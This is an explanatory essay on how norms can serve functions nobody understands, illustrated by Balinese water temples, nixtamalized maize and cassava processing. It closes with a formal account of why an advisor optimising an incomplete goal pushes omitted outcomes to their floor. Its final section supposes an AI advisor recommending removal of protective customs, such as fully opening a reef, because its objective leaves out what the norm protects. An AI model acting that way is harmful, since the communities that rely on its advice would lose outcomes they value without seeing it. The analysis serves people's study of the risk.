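# Risks of AI advisors recommending the removal of norms whose function nobody understands

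## How a norm can work without anyone knowing why

A norm is a rule of behavior, written or unwritten, that members of a group follow and expect others to follow. Examples include queueing, fasting before a feast day, a hospital's rule that a second nurse must check certain doses, and a clause in a tax code. Some norms have a hidden function, which is a useful effect that neither the people who follow the norm nor anyone advising them can state.

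People who want to raise output or cut costs look for rules that nobody can justify, and a norm with a hidden function looks just like one of those. AI advisors, meaning AI systems whose recommendations people or institutions use in deciding what to change, now give advice on which rules to drop. A couple might ask a chatbot whether to keep up a family custom, a manager might ask which sign-offs to remove, and a legislator's staff might ask which parts of a statute serve no purpose. Some governments have used AI tools on their own regulations. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) even calls chatbots "cultural models", a term for those from whom people learn how things are done.

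*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, which nobody can put into words in a standard way. This distinction is about the rule and not its effects, so even an explicit norm, such as one printed on a wall, can have a function that nobody can name.

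Communities in Fiji developed protective food taboos without anyone knowing why the taboos work. Many marine species in the Fijian diet contain toxins that are particularly dangerous for pregnant women and perhaps for nursing infants, and the taboos forbid women to eat those species during pregnancy and breastfeeding. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), the taboos reduce fish poisoning in that period. Women in these communities share the same taboos but give quite different explanations for them, and they pass on little about the subject except the taboos themselves.

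### How useful norms spread

Cultural evolution is the usual explanation for how a norm can work without anyone knowing why. A population's practices and beliefs change over time because they vary, people copy them, and some succeed more than others.

The process starts with variation in what people do, some of it deliberate and much of it accidental. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* that people understate how much novelty comes from error.

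Then people copy selectively, and one rule is to copy the successful. In an example from Boyd and colleagues, your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. It is thicker, it tapers less, and he attaches the sinew with a different plait. You copy all three features, although only the plait made the difference. Copying the thickness does no harm, and bows will improve as long as plaiting and power reliably go together. Someone who combines the bow design of the best local bowyer with the plaiting of the best hunter in the next community may end up with a better bow than anyone made before, without inventing anything. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews laboratory experiments in which solutions improved down a chain of participants who did not correctly understand why the solutions worked.

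Learners also copy people with prestige, which is an indirect way of copying the successful. People grant prestige to those they believe have valuable skills and knowledge, as *The Big Man Mechanism* explains, and learners defer to them. The Fijian taboos spread this way, from prestigious women to others. Prestige is a less reliable guide than success, because a person's prestige may not match their skill. According to *Formalising prestige bias*, copying the prestigious builds up beneficial culture when prestige and success go together, but it can also spread traits that don't benefit the copier.

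People also copy the majority. In the models of Boyd and colleagues, this habit becomes dominant when only a few people could solve the problem from their own observations and the environment does not change too fast. Most people then ignore their own evidence, do what is common around them, and make only small changes. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that no small improvement could ever spread in a population that only copied the majority.

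Boyd and colleagues show that copying does not benefit a population merely because it saves people the effort of learning for themselves. While copiers are rare, they do well because they get a good answer without having to find it. So copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information goes out of date as the world changes. Copying keeps spreading until the harm from outdated information cancels the benefit of the saved effort, leaving the population no better off on average than one with no copying. Selective copying avoids this outcome. People learn for themselves when the evidence is good and copy when it is poor, they start from the last generation's improved version, and they choose whom to copy by results.

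Henrich told Patel that a norm with a very large benefit can spread very quickly, while one with a tiny benefit might need 1,000 years. There is some dispute about how much copying matters. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role* cites researchers who doubt that culture needs faithful copying to accumulate.

### Causal opacity

A practice is causally opaque when people cannot tell which of its steps produce its result, or how. Henrich uses this idea throughout a chapter of *The Secret of Our Success*, which the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* excerpts at length. The chapter opens with the laborious processing of manioc, a root that can release cyanide.

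People can understand part of how a practice works without understanding all of it. When researchers questioned Hadza hunters in Tanzania about their bows, the hunters understood some of the mechanics but missed other parts, such as the importance of how the wood compresses. When fieldworkers ask people why they make a bow or keep a taboo the way they do, Henrich told Patel, a typical answer is "It's our custom." An advisor that asks for a justification and gets that reply has learned very little about whether the norm serves a useful function.

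Children readily copy practices whose purpose they cannot see. In one family of experiments, an adult opens a puzzle box to get a reward, mixing necessary actions with pointless ones. Children copy all of them, even those that look unnecessary on inspection, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones and so open the box more efficiently. Henrich argues that much of what people inherit is unlike a puzzle box, because the consequences of skipping a step appear late or cannot be traced back to it.

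Some practices may even depend on people not understanding how they work. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat the shoulder blade of a caribou over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Caribou learn to avoid places where they have met people, so a hunter who keeps returning to spots where he has had luck becomes predictable. The cracks form more or less at random, so a hunter who follows them is hard to predict. Henrich says only that the ritual "may have" worked as a randomizer, and this explanation is plausible rather than demonstrated. If it is right, hunters who learned that the cracks can't show where caribou are would probably drop the ritual or overrule it, and lose the benefit.

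### The same process keeps useless norms alive

Old norms can still be bad. Robert Boyd, writing for the website Becoming Human, describes credulity as a drawback of learning from others. He argues that people who accept hard-to-understand practices will also accept bad ones, and that if everyone in their community believes in bleeding the sick, they will too.

*Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 480 people fed nine plants in a virtual field, using blue, yellow and red nutrients that cost 2, 6 and 10 units. The best solution, giving each plant a single blue nutrient, was dull. Each person had six tries and then wrote advice for the next "generation", whose members saw the scores and advice of three predecessors and chose one to follow. Half the participants saw grey plants and half saw colored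 ones, which let them match nutrient to plant, or mix blue and red for a purple plant. The colors had no effect on the payoffs.

With grey plants, scores started around 660 and rose by about 17 points a generation. With colored plants, they did not rise significantly over four generations, and players favored color matching, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. The result is uncomfortable because people copied sensibly, following the top scorer 72% of the time with grey plants and 78% with colored ones. The colored-plant groups seem to have got stuck because matching felt so right that they tried fewer alternatives. The game was short and ran for only four generations, so longer chains might have moved away from color matching. Still, the result shows that copying successful people can preserve an expensive habit that does nothing.

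Saral and colleagues list divination among practices that appear to have no effect on their stated outcome. That is compatible with Henrich's reading of the Naskapi bones, in which the stated purpose is to find caribou but the hidden function is to randomize. So a test of whether a norm achieves the purpose its followers give for it can come back negative even if the norm has a hidden function.

### Chesterton's fence

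G. K. Chesterton gave the standard advice about unexplained rules in "The Drift from Domesticity", a chapter of *The Thing* (1929). He imagines a fence or gate across a road. A modern reformer says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A wiser one replies, "I certainly won't let you clear it away. Go away and think." Once the first reformer can explain what the fence is for, the second may let him destroy it.

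Chesterton objects to people removing a fence without first finding out why it is there. He accepts that some fences can go, since a reformer who knows how an institution arose may find that its purposes were bad, or that it no longer serves them. But he argues that the "gate or fence did not grow there", and that somebody put it up with "some reason for thinking it would be a good thing for somebody".

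Finding out why someone put it there works for a fence, but many norms developed without anyone designing them. If Boyd and colleagues are right about the Fijian taboos, no founder ever surveyed the toxins and drew up the list, so there are no founder's reasons to find. Popular versions of the parable tend to obscure this. Farnam Street's *Chesterton's Fence*, for instance, asserts that "each norm became a norm to serve some purpose". Some norms did, but others were copied along with useful practices, like the thickness of the uncle's bow.

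Knowing a norm's origin can mislead people about its function. When guns reached West Greenland, Inuit hunters could not use them from kayaks, because the boat veered off before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, in imitation of a European ship's rudder. It was noisy and the fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but did so poorly, and out of "bashfulness" hid their rudders under the waterline. The hidden plates turned out to steady the kayak well enough to shoot from, and over the next 50 years they developed into the modern keel. Boyd and colleagues use this story to show how innovations arise, but it also poses a problem for Chesterton's rule. A reformer who followed the rule by researching only the plate's origin would learn that hunters put it under water out of embarrassment,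 and could conclude that it was safe to remove.

### Four situations that look alike

When an advisor finds no reason for a norm, any of these may be true:

- The norm has a function and nobody knows it, as with the Fijian taboos.
- Somebody knows the function and nobody asked them. The person may be on the night shift, or retired.
- Somebody once wrote the reason down, and the record has gone missing.
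- There is no function.

In each case, the advisor sees a rule that has drawbacks and no stated justification. Asking more people can uncover the reason if somebody knows it, and searching archives can uncover it if somebody wrote it down. Neither method can reveal a function that nobody has ever known, or establish that the rule has no function.

The research on cultural evolution is mostly about practices whose function nobody knows, while the plant experiment is about practices that have no function. These are the hard cases, because interviewing people can't show which kind a practice is. Regulations are often easier to assess, since legislatures and agencies tend to leave written records.

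A norm can also lose its function. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without its rationale do fine until the materials or the environment change, and then cannot tell how to adjust it. A norm that protected people from spoiled meat may serve little purpose once everyone owns a refrigerator, and people who never knew its function have no way to notice the change.

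### Two ways to be wrong

Wrongful removal means dropping a norm whose hidden function did more good than the norm did harm. Wrongful retention means keeping a norm that does more harm than good in case it has a hidden function. Chesterton's parable is a warning only about removal, and readers of the anthropology can easily pick up the same bias.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland show how much harm an inherited custom can do. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, which probably included the last working examples of these tools. For about forty years the group remembered the tools but could not make them, and its numbers fell. When Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once and the population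 grew. The burial custom may still have done some good in ordinary times.

The practices that cultural evolution spreads are "useful" in the sense that they help people survive, reproduce and attract imitators. The University of Notre Dame's essay objects that such practices need not be moral, truthful, pleasant or efficient. A rule that keeps daughters at home might serve a real function by holding a clan together and helping it outlast its neighbors, but the daughters could still have good reason to want the rule gone.

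## What happened when working practices were dropped

The best-studied case of a government ending a customary practice to raise output comes from Bali. Writers on cultural evolution often cite it alongside the histories of maize and cassava, two crops from the Americas that spread around the world without their first growers' methods of preparing them. All three histories are more complicated than their popular versions.

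### Rice and water temples in Bali

Balinese farmers grow rice on terraces fed by steep volcanic rivers. Farmers who share a water source belong to an association called a subak, which has 50 to 400 members and covers from 4 to more than 800 hectares, according to *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*. Neighboring subaks agree on planting dates at water temples. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes ten subaks below one weir, a low dam that diverts river water into canals. Their representatives meet at a temple once a year to choose a cropping pattern for 350 hectares.

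Galesic explains in *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up* that planting dates have to balance water supply against pest control. If everyone plants together, all the fields need water at once and those farthest from the source run short, but if neighbors plant at different times, pests always have a growing field to move to. Under the temple schedules, neighboring subaks plant together and then leave their fields fallow together, which starves the pests, while other groups of subaks follow a different calendar and draw their water at a different time. Lansing and Miller cite field data in which pests took around 1% of the crop when harvests were synchronized and more than 50% under continual cropping.

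In the early 1970s Indonesia could not grow enough rice. The Balinese government followed the advice of Asian Development Bank consultants and adopted the fast-maturing, high-yielding varieties of the Green Revolution. It legally required farmers to grow two or three crops of them a year. Subaks lost the right to set their own irrigation schedules, and officials told each farmer to plant as often as possible. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70% of the terraces in southern Bali.

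Harvests rose at first, but within two years agricultural and irrigation workers were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations", according to *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017). Officials answered each outbreak with a new variety of rice. When brown planthoppers destroyed crops, farmers switched to a resistant variety, IR-36, which was soon struck by the tungro virus. Another variety, PB 50, reduced the damage from tungro but was vulnerable to a fungus. Output fell dramatically between 1982 and 1985, and in some areas pests took nearly the whole crop. Farmers remember the period as *poso*, a time of hunger and failed harvests.

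The worst harvests came several years after the first reports of pests. The series of new crop varieties may help explain the delay, since each one worked for a while and made the trouble look like a problem with the seed.

Priests and farmers argued early on that the temple schedules controlled pests and shared out water. *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, recounts that government planners dismissed this as resistance to change because they thought the temples had only a religious role. Official reports referred to a "rice cult". In 1985 the public works department in Tabanan, Bali's largest rice-growing district, accepted the farmers' view and blamed the pest outbreaks on continuous planting where water was plentiful and uncoordinated planting where it was scarce. Harvests began to recover only when farmers chose to return to synchronized planting,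 and an evaluation team from the Asian Development Bank later acknowledged this.

The function of the schedules was less hidden than that of the Fijian food taboos. Many farmers could explain it, but the advisers did not believe them. Perhaps nobody could have said how large each synchronized block should be, or shown that the blocks together worked well for a whole river. J. Stephen Lansing, an anthropologist who had come to Bali in 1979 to study temple ritual, set out to show that they did, using a computer.

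### The Lansing and Kremer simulation

Lansing had already tried to persuade development officials that the temples managed the fields, but the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets* records that the officials carried on with their plan. He then worked with James Kremer, an ecologist who built computer models, and they published their results in 1993.

Kremer modeled the land between two rivers, the Oos and the Petanu, with its 172 subaks and 12 catchment basins. For each basin he worked out how rainfall turns into stream flow. He placed every subak in the network of rivers, dams and temples, and added data on each crop's ripening time and potential yield, how fast pests multiply on it and how far they spread. The program then calculated river flow, irrigation demand, rice growth and pest numbers for every subak, month by month, and finally the harvest.

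Kremer then tested the model against real harvests by entering the actual rainfall and the schedule each subak had followed, and comparing the predicted yields with measured ones. Across two harvests in 1989, the correlation was about 0.90. That is a good fit, but it covers only the schedules in use in 1989, so the model's predictions for other schedules are extrapolations.

After checking the model, the two researchers held the environment constant and varied how the subaks coordinated their planting. In one run, each subak picked its schedule at random, which is roughly what happened during the Green Revolution. In another, all 172 planted together, and in a third, half planted a month after the rest. A fourth run used the clusters that the temples had set. They compared seven systems in all, according to *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 *Boston Globe* report reprinted by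 the International Water Management Institute. When the subaks planted independently, pests eventually destroyed up to 100% of the crop. The temple system did best with both the traditional rice and the new varieties.

The planners had wrongly treated the new seed and the new calendar as one package. In the model, the new seed did better on the old calendar.

A further experiment simulated how such a system could arise without a designer. Every subak started with a random schedule. At the end of each simulated year, it compared its harvest with those of its four closest neighbors and, if one of them had done better, copied that neighbor's schedule. Wei and colleagues report that average harvests rose from 4.9 to 8.6 tons per hectare. These are simulated harvests, so they do not measure what Bali lost. Within ten simulated years, the schedules settled into a pattern much like the one the temples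 used. The subaks were following the "copy the successful" rule from the theory of cultural evolution, and they found a good regional arrangement even though none of them looked beyond its neighbors.

Lansing and Kremer showed the program to the high priest of the lake temple and two officials from the irrigation project. Both sides found it useful. The officials wanted it installed in their own offices because they thought it was too technical for the farmers.

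### Why upstream farmers cooperate

A farmer at the top of a canal can take all the water he wants, so it is puzzling that he would adjust his planting to suit farmers downstream. Lansing and Miller explain this with a game between two farmers, who each plant on one of two dates. An undamaged harvest counts as 1. If both plant on the same date, the upstream farmer gets 1 and the downstream farmer gets 1 − δ because he runs short of water. If they plant on different dates, pests move between the fields and each farmer gets 1 − ρ.

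Suppose a full harvest is 1, the water shortage reduces it by 0.4, and the pests reduce it by 0.5. The downstream farmer harvests 0.6 by planting at the same time as his neighbor and 0.5 by planting at a different time, so both farmers want to synchronize. They only need a way to agree on a date, and a temple can provide one without any power to punish.

If pests reduce each farmer's harvest by only 0.3, synchronized planting still gives the larger total, 1.6 against 1.4. But the downstream farmer now does better by staggering, with 0.7 instead of 0.6, so cooperation breaks down unless the upstream farmer gives up some water. In general, planting together produces more rice whenever ρ is greater than δ/2, but both farmers want it only when ρ is at least δ. When ρ is between those two values, a rise in pest damage can increase the total harvest by giving the downstream farmer a reason to cooperate.

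If this is right, upstream farmers should worry about pests and downstream farmers about water. In 1998 interviewers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks which was the worse problem. Within a subak, upstream farmers named the two about equally often, while nearly all the other farmers named water. The contrast was sharper where one subak got most of its water from another. Farmers in the upper subak worried mainly about pests, and those in the lower one about water.

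### The 2017 follow-up

Lansing and colleagues returned to the question in 2017 with a simpler model and satellite images. They placed 10,000 farms on a square grid and gave each one of four planting schedules at random. Each farm's harvest follows from a short formula:

H = 5 − a / (0.1 + p) − b × w

Here p is the share of nearby farms that keep the same schedule, and w is the share of all farms that do. The second term is the loss to pests, which shrinks as more neighbors keep the same schedule. The third is the loss from water shortage, which grows as more of the region plants at once. The numbers a and b set how much pests and water matter.

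In one run of the model, a, which scales pest losses, was 0.5 and b, which scales water losses, was 9.6. At the random start, about a quarter of a farm's neighbors follow the same schedule as it does, so it loses about 1.4 to pests and 2.4 to water shortage, leaving a harvest of roughly 1.2. If all of its neighbors follow its schedule but only a quarter of the region does, the pest loss falls below 0.5 and the harvest rises to about 2.1. If the whole region adopted a single schedule, the water loss alone would exceed the potential harvest, so the best arrangement is for neighboring farms to share a schedule while different parts of the region follow different ones.

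The patchwork arose through imitation. After each cycle, every farmer copied the best-performing of his four nearest neighbors, and a small fraction of farms changed schedule at random. Harvests came close to their maximum within ten cycles, which is five years at two crops a year. Copying the majority of neighbors worked about as fast. Copying a neighbor at random gave worse harvests, and copying the minority gave no improvement.

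The team then compared the grid with satellite images of six rice-growing regions, in which fields at different stages of growth appear as colored patches. Patch sizes followed a power law, with many small patches and few large ones. In the Gianyar region, the number of patches above a given size was roughly inversely proportional to that size. The model produced the same distribution when b was about 20 times a, the ratio at which losses from pests and losses from water balance.

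The match supports the idea that Balinese farmers trade off pest damage against water shortage, but does not prove it. Lansing and colleagues acknowledge that power laws arise for many reasons, and they tuned the model's parameters to Bali. The paper also suggests why the planners missed what the schedules did. Neighboring patches differ in size and crop age, which makes it hard for an observer to see that they belong to one system.

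The model contains no temples, calendars or priests. Lansing and colleagues think these help farmers adjust when conditions change, but the model's result depends only on neighbors copying each other. This fits what happened during the Green Revolution, when farmers kept their temple ceremonies and gave up only the planting cycles, and the harvests failed. An advisor who asked whether the "temple system" was useful would have been asking about several things at once, only some of which kept the pests down.

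### Disputes over the Balinese case

Some critics object to how this account treats politics. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich argued in 1999 that the simulation presents Balinese irrigation almost as a natural system, and so leaves out the colonial and later governments that shaped it. Lansing published a reply the following year. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet’s paper*, disputes the claim that temples and commoner priests ran irrigation without any lords or rulers. Other historians have found evidence that kings took part in irrigation in at least one precolonial kingdom, Mengwi. Lansing holds that farmers met at the temples and made the decisions, and that priests performed rituals but did not control the water.

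A model in which good schedules emerge from imitation shows that they could have arisen without a ruler, but not that they did. Royal and local management may well have existed side by side. This matters if Bali is used as an example of a norm that nobody designed, but much less for explaining what happened in the 1970s, since synchronized fallows would starve pests no matter who ordered them.

Another objection is that synchronized fallows starve not only pests but also the wasps and other insects that prey on them. In Java, synchronized planting controlled pests well over areas of 10 to 100 hectares with short fallows, but poorly over thousands of hectares with long ones, apparently because the predators recovered too late. Lansing's own surveys in Bali in the 1990s found fewer pests of every kind where subaks synchronized. When other researchers reran the 1993 model, they found that its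 ability to organize itself depended on its assumptions about pests and about how farmers decide.

The causes are also hard to separate, because farmers changed their seed, fertilizer, pesticides and calendar in the same few years. Lansing and Miller note that the new varieties tended to be much more susceptible to pests, and Lansing accepts that the pesticides killed predators too, so some of the damage would probably have occurred even on the old calendar. The recovery after farmers synchronized again is good evidence that the calendar mattered a great deal, but nobody kept a comparison group, so it is uncertain how much of the loss the calendar change explains.

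### Maize without lime

Cooks in Mexico and Central America traditionally boil dried maize with lime or wood ash, steep it overnight, rinse it and grind it into dough. This process, called nixtamalization, loosens the kernels' tough skins and makes a dough that holds together, and any cook could give those reasons for it. It also helps prevent pellagra, a deadly disease that no cook had reason to connect with lime.

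Pellagra is a disease caused by a lack of niacin (vitamin B3), which cells need to release energy from food. Maize contains niacin, but most of it is bound to larger molecules that people can't digest. An alkali such as lime breaks those bonds and frees the niacin. The body can also make niacin from tryptophan, one of the building blocks of protein, but it takes about 60 milligrams of tryptophan to make 1 milligram of niacin. Maize protein has little tryptophan, so people who live almost entirely on untreated maize run short of both.

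European growers adopted maize without learning nixtamalization, the practice of treating it with lime. European mills could grind dry maize well, so the lime would have looked like unnecessary work. In the American South, people came closer to dropping a practice they already had. Native Americans and settlers there made hominy by soaking maize in lye, but by 1900 poor families ate mostly plain cornmeal. Commercial mills had also begun to remove the germ of the kernel, which kept meal from going rancid on long journeys but removed some of the remaining nutrients.

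Maize brought early gains. It gave more food per acre than wheat, and in northern Italy peasants could live on maize porridge while landowners sold the wheat. Cornmeal was also cheap and kept well.

Pellagra starts with a rash on skin exposed to sunlight and progresses to diarrhea, dementia and often death. The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described it among poor peasants in 1735. Italy had about 100,000 cases in the early 1880s. In the United States, doctors hardly noticed the disease until 1906, when 88 patients at an asylum in Alabama fell ill with it and 57 died. By 1940 it had affected some three million Americans and killed around 100,000.

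A person can eat a bad diet for months before the pellagra rash appears. The people who fell ill were also poor, lived close together and shared much else besides maize, so doctors had many other possible causes to consider. The Italian physician Cesare Lombroso blamed a poison in moldy maize, and in 1902 Italy passed a law aimed partly at spoiled grain. An American commission that studied mill villages in South Carolina concluded that the disease was probably infectious.

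Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service noticed in 1914 that staff at asylums and orphanages never caught pellagra from the inmates. He added milk, meat, eggs and beans to the meals at two orphanages in Mississippi, and the disease almost disappeared there. In 1915 he put 11 healthy prisoners, who had volunteered in exchange for pardons, on a diet of mostly maize, other starches and syrup. Six developed the pellagra rash within about six months. To test whether the disease was infectious, Goldberger and other volunteers injected themselves with patients' blood and swallowed their skin scales, and none fell ill.

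That established diet as the cause but did not identify the missing nutrient. Conrad Elvehjem showed in 1937 that niacin cured the equivalent disease in dogs, and doctors soon cured people with it. The role of the lime became clear only around 1951, through feeding experiments on rats, more than two centuries after Casal's description.

This history clearly shows that a practice can have an important effect nobody suspects, but it is weaker evidence that nixtamalization developed because it prevented pellagra, since the better dough would have been reason enough. Other foods also protected people. Mexican families ate beans, which supply tryptophan, and pellagra declined in the American South where farmers replaced some of their cotton with food crops. People who eat a varied diet can safely leave out the lime, as most of the world does today.

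### Cassava and cyanide

Cassava, also called manioc, grows on poor soil and survives drought. Its roots contain linamarin, which releases cyanide when an enzyme in the plant breaks it down. Intact cells keep the enzyme and the linamarin apart. Grating or long soaking ruptures the cells, so the two mix and the cyanide escapes into the air or washes away. Boiling a whole root can destroy the enzyme before it breaks down the linamarin. "Sweet" varieties need only peeling and thorough cooking, but "bitter" ones contain far more linamarin and need much longer treatment.

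In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend about a quarter of their working day processing bitter manioc. They scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fiber, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Henrich considers what would happen if a woman dropped the steps that seemed unnecessary and just boiled the roots. The roots would no longer taste bitter, nobody would fall ill after dinner, and she would save hours of work. But the cyanide left in the roots would harm her family over years, and she would be unlikely to trace the harm to her cooking. According to Henrich, something similar happened in Africa because the Portuguese brought manioc from South America without the processing methods.

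The best evidence on shortcuts comes from the Bandundu region of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where families made bitter cassava roots safe by soaking them for about three days. In the 1970s a new road connected the region to the capital, Kinshasa, and cassava became a cash crop. To earn more, some households cut the soaking to a day or two, which let them sell more roots sooner. No official told them to shorten it, and their income rose.

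The harm was konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of both legs that mostly strikes children and young women. A team that included the physicians Thorkild Tylleskär and Hans Rosling surveyed an area of fewer than 7,000 inhabitants and found 110 people living with konzo and 24 more who had died after developing it. The outbreak had begun in about 1974, and the team published its findings in 1991. Konzo follows weeks of high cyanide intake in people who eat little protein, because the body needs sulfur from protein to neutralize cyanide. Most cases therefore came in the dry season, when other food was scarce. This timing made the cause harder to see, as did the fact that many families took the same shortcut without anyone falling ill.

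Measurements show that soaking cassava for four hours has no effect on its cyanide, while 18 to 24 hours can halve it and several days can reduce it more than sixfold. The international limit for cyanide in cassava flour is 10 parts per million.

People also cut cassava processing short when they are hungry. During a drought in 1981, doctors counted 1,102 cases of konzo in Nampula province, Mozambique. Telling those families to follow the traditional method would have done little to help, because they had almost nothing else to eat.

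### What is left of Henrich's account

There are serious objections to the Tukanoan story. People can tell that cassava is dangerous, because bitter roots taste bitter and badly processed flour can poison people within hours. In Uganda in 2017, 98 people fell ill and two died after eating flour that averaged 88 parts per million of cyanide, with symptoms appearing four to six hours after the meal. People who saw that happen could work out that processing matters. Amazonian farmers also bred sweet and bitter varieties and kept them separate for thousands of years, which would be hard to do without noticing how they differ. Careful observation and deliberate experiment could explain much of the method without blind selection. Henrich would reply that boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents the sudden illness, but the slow damage continues without those warnings.

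Another objection is that nobody has weighed the benefits against the drawbacks. Spending a quarter of every working day on processing is a heavy burden. Cassava also fed Africans in places and seasons where other crops failed, and it may have prevented more deaths than cyanide caused. People in rich countries eat convenience foods knowing that these may shorten their lives, and few would call that irrational. African families who process cassava quickly may be making a similar trade-off, though they can only make it knowingly if someone has told them about the harm that develops slowly.

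The evidence from the Amazon is also weak. One researcher reported that none of the disorders linked to cassava in Africa had turned up among the Tukanoans or other Amazonian peoples who live on it. That fits Henrich's account, but these peoples could also have avoided the disorders by eating more protein from fish or by adapting genetically to the plant, or the disorders could have gone unnoticed because too few doctors were looking for them. The genetic explanation is only a conjecture, but nobody has ruled it out.

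Many African communities soak, ferment, grate or dry their cassava. People in Bandundu had a processing method that worked until they shortened it.

Given these objections, cassava is no longer a clear example of a norm whose function nobody knew. People in Bandundu may well have known that soaking made bitter roots fit to eat. But they had no way of knowing how much of the soaking they could safely skip, because roots soaked for one day look and taste acceptable and most people who eat them stay well. This claim is narrower than Henrich's and has better evidence. It also describes a more common situation, in which someone relaxes a rule instead of abolishing it and the relaxed version seems to work just as well.

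### Early gains and delayed harm

In all three cases, the result people were watching improved almost at once. Balinese farmers harvested more rice, Italian landowners had more wheat to sell, and Congolese households earned more from cassava. The harm took from two years to several decades to become clear. It was spread over many people, and it depended on something besides the practice, such as the neighbors' planting dates or the amount of protein in the diet. Every one of these changes would have passed a one-season trial that measured only output.

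A longer trial would have caught only the damage in Bali. There it eventually reduced the rice harvest, which the government wanted to increase, so anyone still tracking the yield would have seen it. Pellagra and konzo could occur without showing up in the figures for grain or sales. Health was an omitted outcome, meaning something people value that the stated goal does not measure, and only someone tracking illness could have noticed the problem.

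These cases are famous because they went badly. People who drop a pointless rule without harm rarely write about it, so these three cases can't show how often removing a norm leads to disaster.

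## How an AI advisor comes to recommend removal

The planners who set aside Bali's temple calendars pursued a measurable target, trusted official reports over farmers, and saw the worst harvests only years later. An AI advisor can go wrong for the same reasons, and its mistakes can spread further because thousands of communities can consult the same system. In many tests, however, AI models leaned toward leaving things alone.

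### Goals that leave something out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has described a common failure of AI systems as "omitting something from the objective that you do actually care about". *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes this remark and points to a paper that turns it into mathematics, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper models a person who relies on a machine to change the world for them. It describes the world as a list of L attributes, each of which measures something the person values, and it makes these assumptions:

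- The person's overall satisfaction, U, rises whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited. A cost function C also rises with every attribute and has to stay at or below zero. Once the machine has used up all the slack, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The machine's goal depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those. The machine keeps changing the world until the goal is as high as it can go.

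Under the first theorem, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its minimum if this process settles down. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the goal, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Reaching the floor may be harmless if the floor is high. The second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. For any level of satisfaction u, however low, the machine eventually pushes satisfaction down to u or below, whichever attributes the goal includes, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every u, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a compact set. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than u.

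Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s), the satisfaction a person gains per unit of resources spent on it. The guarantee holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows and two further technical conditions are met. The machine keeps putting resources into what the goal measures long after the added satisfaction stops justifying them.

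In one illustration, the designers of a content recommendation system value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only two of these in the system's goal. Whichever two they include, satisfaction rises at first, levels off and then falls.

### A norm as a constraint

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine must hold all the attributes omitted from its goal at their starting values, any gain in a suitably chosen goal is a real gain for the person. They do not discuss norms, but a norm with a hidden function provides similar protection for one outcome, keeping it from falling even though nobody has written it into the goal. To an advisor, the norm looks like only an obstacle, because it limits progress on the goal and protects nothing that the goal measures.

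Suppose an island has a reef of 100 square kilometers, and custom closes 36 of them to fishing, though nobody knows why. Fish breed in the closed part and restock the rest in later years. Let the value of this year's catch be the square root of the open area, and the value of future catches be the square root of the closed area, so that each extra square kilometer adds a little less than the one before.

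| Area closed (km²) | This year's catch | Future catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 36 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An advisor with the stated goal of raising this year's catch will recommend opening the whole reef. The catch rises by 25%, and the total falls from 14 to 10. A more capable advisor with the same goal would give the same advice, because the goal includes no reason to keep part of the reef closed.

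Suppose the islanders had started with 64 square kilometers closed. Opening 14 would have made them better off, and opening 28 would have left them no worse off than with all 64 closed. So if they relax the custom slightly and things go well, they learn little about what would happen if they dropped it.

### When the theorem does not apply

The advisor in the reef example would be right if future catches mattered only a fifth as much. The islanders would then get 8 + 1.2 = 9.2 with 36 square kilometers closed and 10 with none closed. The omitted outcome would still fall to its floor, but that loss would be smaller than the gain. Keeping the custom unchanged would be wrongful retention, although closing about four square kilometers would do slightly better than closing none.

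The theorem also doesn't support keeping a rule that does nothing. A useless rule wastes resources. In the model, this waste is slack, so removing the rule can raise the goal without lowering anything else.

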